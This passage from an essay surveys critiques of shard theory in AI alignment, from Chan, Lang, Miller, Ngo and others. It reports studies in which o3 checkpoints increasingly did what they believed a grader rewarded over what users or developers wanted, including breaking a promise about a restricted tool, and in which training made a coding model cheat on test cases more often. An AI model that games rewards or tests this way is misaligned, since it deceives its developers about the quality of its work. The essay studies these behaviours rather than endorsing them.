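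- The first comes true if a published result shows a system that makes a reward optimizer's choice more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. Standard reinforcement learning must have produced the behaviour, without instructions or demonstrations telling the system to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself.
- The second comes true if the first does and there is evidence that the model wasn't imitating what it had read about AI. For example, the result might recur in a model trained without any text about AI.

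These forecasts come much closer to Anthis's idea of a falsifiable claim than anything in the 2022 essays. But the first is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A model that reliably gave up its task for reward but never tampered with the reward signal would fit the definition without fulfilling the forecast.

The closest evidence from 2026 falls into that gap. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the system that scores its answers, rewards one style of code while the developer wants another. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the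 two copies use a given style, so if the first used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps in comparisons that left the grader out, such as user against developer, stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Late in training, whether it kept that promise also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

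This is more awkward for Turner than hardcoded test answers are. The late versions of o3 often did what they thought would earn reward even when they believed that the user or developer wanted something else, which is at least close to choosing the reward over the pizza. The result doesn't fulfil his first forecast, because the researchers reported no test of whether o3 would tamper with the signal. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes models that pursue the grader's approval only as a means to something else. The result can't decide the second forecast either, because o3 was trained on text about AI before its reinforcement learning began.

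None of this tests whether o3 is made of shards. Turner wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning could strengthen shards that seek reward, so shard theory could accommodate a reward optimizer if one appeared. An agent with one fixed goal unrelated to reward would have no shards, yet it would fit his forecasts equally well. The grader gap could become a test of shards if someone measured it both on tasks like those in o3's training and on unfamiliar ones. Shard theory implies that the grader should have more influence on the familiar tasks, whereas a model that only sought reward should follow the grader wherever it expected to be graded.

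## How other researchers judged shard theory's claims

Like Anthis, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Team Shard, tried to work out what shard theory claimed. In December 2022 he condensed it into nine theses and gave his opinion of each. He cited Anthis's post as similar in motivation to his own, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting Team Shard in a few places.

| Thesis | Chan's opinion |
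|---|---|
| 1. Agents are made of shards | Not convinced that shards are the right level of analysis |
| 2. Most shards care about things in the world model, such as juice, rather than sensations or reward | Agrees that smart agents have world models |
| 3. Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Agrees that learning shapes an agent's insides, but finds the bidding unspecified |
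| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent ends up pursuing | Thinks it is a decent first approximation |
| 5. Shards that plan strategically take control | Expects agents to become more coherent, but is unsure how |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the course of training and little on the network's design | Accepts some of the first part and is confused about the second |
| 7. Designers can reliably produce chosen values by varying the rewards | Possible in principle, difficult in practice |
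| 8. Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training rewards but differs elsewhere) is not a separate problem for alignment | Sympathetic, but still finds it useful to study separately |
| 9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form | Defers to experts, but doesn't recognise his own experience in it |

### Claims definite enough to test

Chan could find no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent. He wasn't sure how he would identify one even in himself. The theory also didn't specify how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the shards' bids combine into an action. He urged Team Shard to make a working definition a priority, even a toy one.

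He also proposed experiments, including looking for shards inside small agents like those Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner's group soon did this with the maze network and found channels that tracked the cheese. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a shard, so this addressed only part of Chan's complaint.

Another was to measure how far an agent's values depend on the course of its training and on the network's design. Chan already had some evidence from networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. These networks add by combining waves of particular frequencies. A small transformer (the design behind most language models) used three to five main frequencies, whereas a simpler network of similar size used up to 50. Transformers with the same data and settings but different random starting points also settled on different frequencies.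 This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use training alone to control what forms in a network. But differences in how networks add don't obviously imply differences in their values.

Chan gave a longer argument for doubting the fourth thesis. A robot that trains in one room may learn to go for red objects because the bin happens to be red. If it trains in thousands of rooms, with bins of every colour, that habit no longer earns reward. Chan expected broad training to remove such substitutes one after another, and so favour agents that pursue some representation of the reward itself.

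Turner replied that arguments of this kind leave out the mechanism. Wolves with sniper rifles would have a great advantage over other wolves, but evolution has no way to produce them. Similarly, an agent may never discover that 300 exact moves in a game trigger a glitch worth a million points, even if training would strongly favour an agent that used it. Chan and Turner disagreed less than this suggests. Chan thought reward hacking quite likely but far from inevitable. Turner gave about a 60% chance that agents would care about reward for its own sake to some extent, and a 2–5% chance that they would make decisions mainly on the basis of something close to reward.

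Leon Lang, who took part in SERI MATS that winter, divided shard theory into separate claims in early 2023, deliberately without reading Chan's division first. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, he called the theory a bag of related claims and thought it confused to ask whether one agreed with it as a whole. Six of his ten main claims don't involve shards. These include the claims that people learn most of their complex values within a lifetime and that the whole course of training, not just the reward function, determines how an agent behaves. He fully agreed with two of the six and tentatively with a third. Of the four claims about shards, he tentatively accepted the definition and was undecided about the rest.

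That definition counts a computation as part of a shard only if it helped to steer the agent towards reward in the past. Suppose a simple reinforcement learning agent spins round, then happens to take a step that earns reward. Credit assignment will probably strengthen the spin as well as the step, but the spin isn't part of a shard because it didn't help. The agent therefore contains some computations that belong to shards and some that don't. Lang couldn't derive a prediction from this, since the word "shard" only labels some of the agent's computations. The definition does suggest that whatever came before a reward will become more likely, but for such an agent that only describes the training algorithm. In support, Lang cited Turner's concession to Anthis that the word "theory" may have been a mistake.

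Lang thought the definition had more content when applied to people, because nobody knows for certain that brains learn by the same rules. The claim that a person's values come from past reinforcement could turn out to be false. Much less is unknown about a simple artificial agent, because its programmers chose the learning rule.

Chan and Lang sorted shard theory by content, whereas Anthis sorted it by the role each part plays in an inquiry. Chan and Lang's divisions make it easier to accept some claims and reject others. Anthis's division also leaves a gap, because his Shard Theory is about brains and his Shard Insight is about what people can do to align an AI, and neither has an obvious place for a description of how trained networks come to value things. Chan's first six theses are mostly descriptions of that kind, and researchers can test them on networks.

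*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) is the clearest attempt to make one of shard theory's claims testable. It treats shards as fairly separate circuits that each promote particular behaviours. According to Lang, this implies that each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it promotes, and that the network converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which gives an action with score s a probability proportional to eˢ.

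Suppose a mouse can only go right or up, one shard adds 2 to the score for right, and another adds 1 to the score for up. The probability of going right is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. Removing the second shard should raise this to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, because the first shard's contribution stays the same. The alternative is "one big circuit", in which every reward adjusts the whole network and no part can be removed without affecting the rest. The essay's author considered the evidence mixed, and thought that Chris Olah's work on image-recognition networks suggested one big circuit.

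Shard theory had lacked a description of a network that isn't made of shards, and this provides one. But Pope and Turner's definition doesn't require separate circuits, so a network could fail the test and still count as sharded by their standard.

### Twins and the blank slate

Other fields already had more evidence on Chan's ninth thesis, which is about people, than on any of the others. Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, had used that evidence in October 2022 to argue that shard theory was a new version of the blank slate, the view that people start with a few innate rewards and learn nearly everything else. He mainly criticized Pope and Turner's assumption that the cortex starts out largely random.

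Miller's argument depends on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, doubling the difference between their correlations on a trait gives a rough estimate of its heritability. For example, if identical twins' political views correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, the heritability is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. The shared home accounts for the other 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation, and individual experience and measurement error account for the remaining 0.55 of the variation.

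Those figures are invented, but the published ones are similar. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and listed studies that found moral and religious values were also heritable. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%, and the shared home typically had a negligible effect. Miller also noted that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argued that if genes only set up a crude reward system before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates.

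Turner didn't dispute that values are heritable. He compared them to mathematical skill, which is also heritable although there was little evolutionary pressure for it. Genes might affect how fast or how flexibly certain regions of the brain learn, or how neurons first connect, and people who differ in these ways would then learn different things from the same lessons.

Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain had strongly influenced shard theory, said that an artificial network can have a carefully planned layout and still learn from scratch. He also said that innate rewards can change with age, as sex drive does at puberty. Such changes would let genes matter more in adults without encoding any learned value.

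These replies show that heritability alone doesn't refute shard theory. Children whose genes make sugar more rewarding will tend to become fonder of juice, and a twin study will find the fondness heritable even though every child learned it. The small effect of the shared home is harder for shard theory to explain. Siblings have the same parents, eat the same meals and often attend the same church, so they should share much of their reinforcement. A shard theorist can say that the reinforcement that matters happens elsewhere, or that siblings experience the same home differently. Either may be true, but the juice example gives no reason to expect it.

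These answers make it hard to think of a heritability figure that would count against the theory, since a high one can be attributed to learning settings and a low one to experience. When a reader of Pope and Turner's September essay asked for falsifiable predictions, the reply from shard theory's side was that critics could challenge the theory's assumptions instead. Evidence that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning would be enough to falsify it, and if evolution built the brain mostly from specialised modules, shards would explain little.

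Miller also gave the example of jumping spiders, whose extra eyes watch for predators behind them and, in his view, amount to a fear of death built into the body. Turner agreed that evolution shapes how animals respond to danger, but repeated his narrower claim that genes can't specify a circuit for detecting thoughts of death. Miller answered that animals adapt so reliably to predators and other dangers that the details of brain development can't constrain evolution much. Turner doubted that such examples could settle the matter. He argued that people notice the dangers animals have adapted to and overlook those that evolution had no way to address, so the living world might look much the same whether or not genes could specify circuits for detecting abstract concepts. If so, examples of adaptation neither support nor refute his view.

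Genetic data could still help if someone looked at the pattern of effects instead of their size. A gene that alters how a region learns should shift many values together, whereas a gene for a dedicated circuit could shift just one. Miller reported that most genes influence many traits, but this is true of bodies as well as minds, so it doesn't favour either side. He didn't think his critique was necessarily fatal to the theory, and imagined a "Shard Theory 2.0" with better genetics.

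Chan had asked to hear from experts on the ninth thesis. In June 2024 a writer posting as ErisApprentice responded with *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, which checks his theses against psychology and neuroscience. Some of the favourable evidence comes from an experiment in which people had to find circles of a given colour, and some colours earned them money. Those colours later caught their attention faster, especially in people who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. This looks much like a learned influence triggered by a particular sight.

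ErisApprentice thought shard theory neglected that people also direct their attention deliberately. Someone on a diet can notice the juice, want it and choose water. Pope and Turner could reply that a shard drives the diet too. Imitation is harder for them to explain. ErisApprentice argued that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others tell or show them, and a child who takes up a cause after reading about it gets no obvious reward like the baby's sip of juice.

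### Old ideas and new words

A reviewer of the September essay on LessWrong judged most of its claims true or roughly true, but almost none of the true ones original. The reviewer traced them to earlier work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, and to models of the mind as many agents. The reviewer thought the new claims, such as the argument about the genome, were mostly confused. The reviewer also said that the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find, and suspected that people on the forum got more credit for renaming an idea than for citing it.

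Comments on the essay provide some support for this. One reader pointed out that bidding closely resembles Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in *The Hungry Brain*. Regions of the lamprey's brain each handle one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, and send bids to a structure called the striatum. These regions all stay switched off until the striatum selects the strongest bid. The reader took the resemblance as independent evidence that shard theory was broadly right. It may be, but the resemblance also means neuroscientists had the idea first. Shard theory adds the claim that learning produces the bidders. One of its developers acknowledged that the theory had inherited an enormous amount of its picture of the brain from Byrnes.

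Turner made a stronger case for novelty in 2025, after an experiment by researchers he had encouraged. They trained a language model on coding tasks and rewarded only answers that didn't cheat by tailoring the code to the particular test cases. After training, the model cheated more often. In some of the rewarded answers, it had considered cheating in its written reasoning before doing the task properly, and training seems to have reinforced that reasoning along with the proper answer. Turner gave Pope and himself "a bunch of points" for this result, which he counted as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it.

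Other researchers gave Turner less credit. Some replied that people had worried long before 2022 about models that earn reward for the wrong reasons, and that an earlier experiment had already produced bad behaviour from faultless training labels. One defended him, arguing that thinking of an interesting experiment is harder than guessing its result, and that his way of looking at reward had helped people think of this one. Another pointed out that the experiment was about what a model writes before its answer, whereas Turner's essay on reward was about the computations that produce the writing. Training could make the same words more likely by strengthening a quite different computation. The result is therefore good evidence that written reasoning affects what a model learns, but weaker evidence for Turner's original claim.

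### From shards to agents

Richard Ngo was harsher about the content. He wrote that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and that it mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. He thought there was a better version, in which heuristics might combine into larger units that pursue goals more and more consistently, so that ordinary concern for other people could grow into thoroughgoing utilitarianism. In his view, shard theorists were so keen to deny that agents maximise a single utility function that they ignored "the most interesting question", how rational agents emerge from shards.

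Another commenter thought shard theory improved on earlier models but saw the same gap in it. The theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another, with little explanation of the stage in between.

Turner had described that ending in an essay on how to train an AI to value diamonds. As the agent learns to reflect on itself, its shards begin to foresee their conflicts and bargain over the future. Each gets a share roughly equal to its chance of winning a fight, so a shard that would win 60% of the time gets about 60% of the future. From then on, the agent behaves as if it had one consistent goal. But shards need considerable foresight to make such a deal, and Pope and Turner had estimated that most shards optimise about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat.

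Chan's summary offers a simpler explanation, though it has a similar weakness. Suppose a health-shard and a sweets-shard each have a score, and a softmax of the scores gives the probability that the person follows each one. If both scores start at 0, the probabilities are equal. If the health-shard then keeps the person out of sweet shops, only the health-shard gets further reinforcement. Once its score reaches 3, with the sweets-shard still at 0, the probability of following the sweets-shard is 1/(1 + e³), just under 5%. This explains how a shard that plans ahead could take over, but it assumes the shard can plan ahead, which is what Ngo wanted explained.

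Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He denied ignoring it, and said he had been trying to write out how planning and reflection could work in an agent made of shards. He also rejected Ngo's summary because "just heuristics" suggested to him shallow statistical tricks, whereas he meant heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

He gave partly personal reasons for not having published more. He said he had got stuck and burned out before he could get past "101-level content". He felt "gaslit" by people who told him that everyone already knew this, or that they had invented it themselves, when they didn't seem to him to understand it. He also felt he was failing to convey his intuitions. Theory had come to seem less important to him too, because he hadn't yet confirmed that real networks develop several context-dependent shards, so he turned to experiments such as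 the maze study. The gap that Ngo pointed out stayed open partly because the person best placed to fill it had stopped trying.

Language models now write out long chains of reasoning, which give an imperfect view of how they reach decisions. In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked what this meant for Chan's nine theses. One commenter replied that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, and describes animals better than adult humans. The commenter thought the theory had correctly suggested that these models aren't maximisers and don't treat reward as their goal. The results that Højmark and colleagues obtained with o3 make the claim about reward less certain.

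The same commenter called the theory "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to more capable systems. A simpler model only tracks things that tend to accompany reward, but a smarter one might form an accurate concept of reward and then adopt it as a goal. Reflection might also make the smarter model more coherent, until it was in effect maximising whatever had won the competition among its shards. The commenter regarded both as the default outcome of greater intelligence. Part of the complaint is that shard theory is compatible with both outcomes, so a designer can't use it to decide which to prepare for.

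The user who started the discussion was unsure whether this was a criticism. Chan already states in the fifth thesis that strategic shards will take control, so shard theory might be meant only for the period before they do. The commenter had first written that the theory would hold until such a shift, then changed "until" to "unless" and suggested that delaying the shift could be one strategy for alignment.
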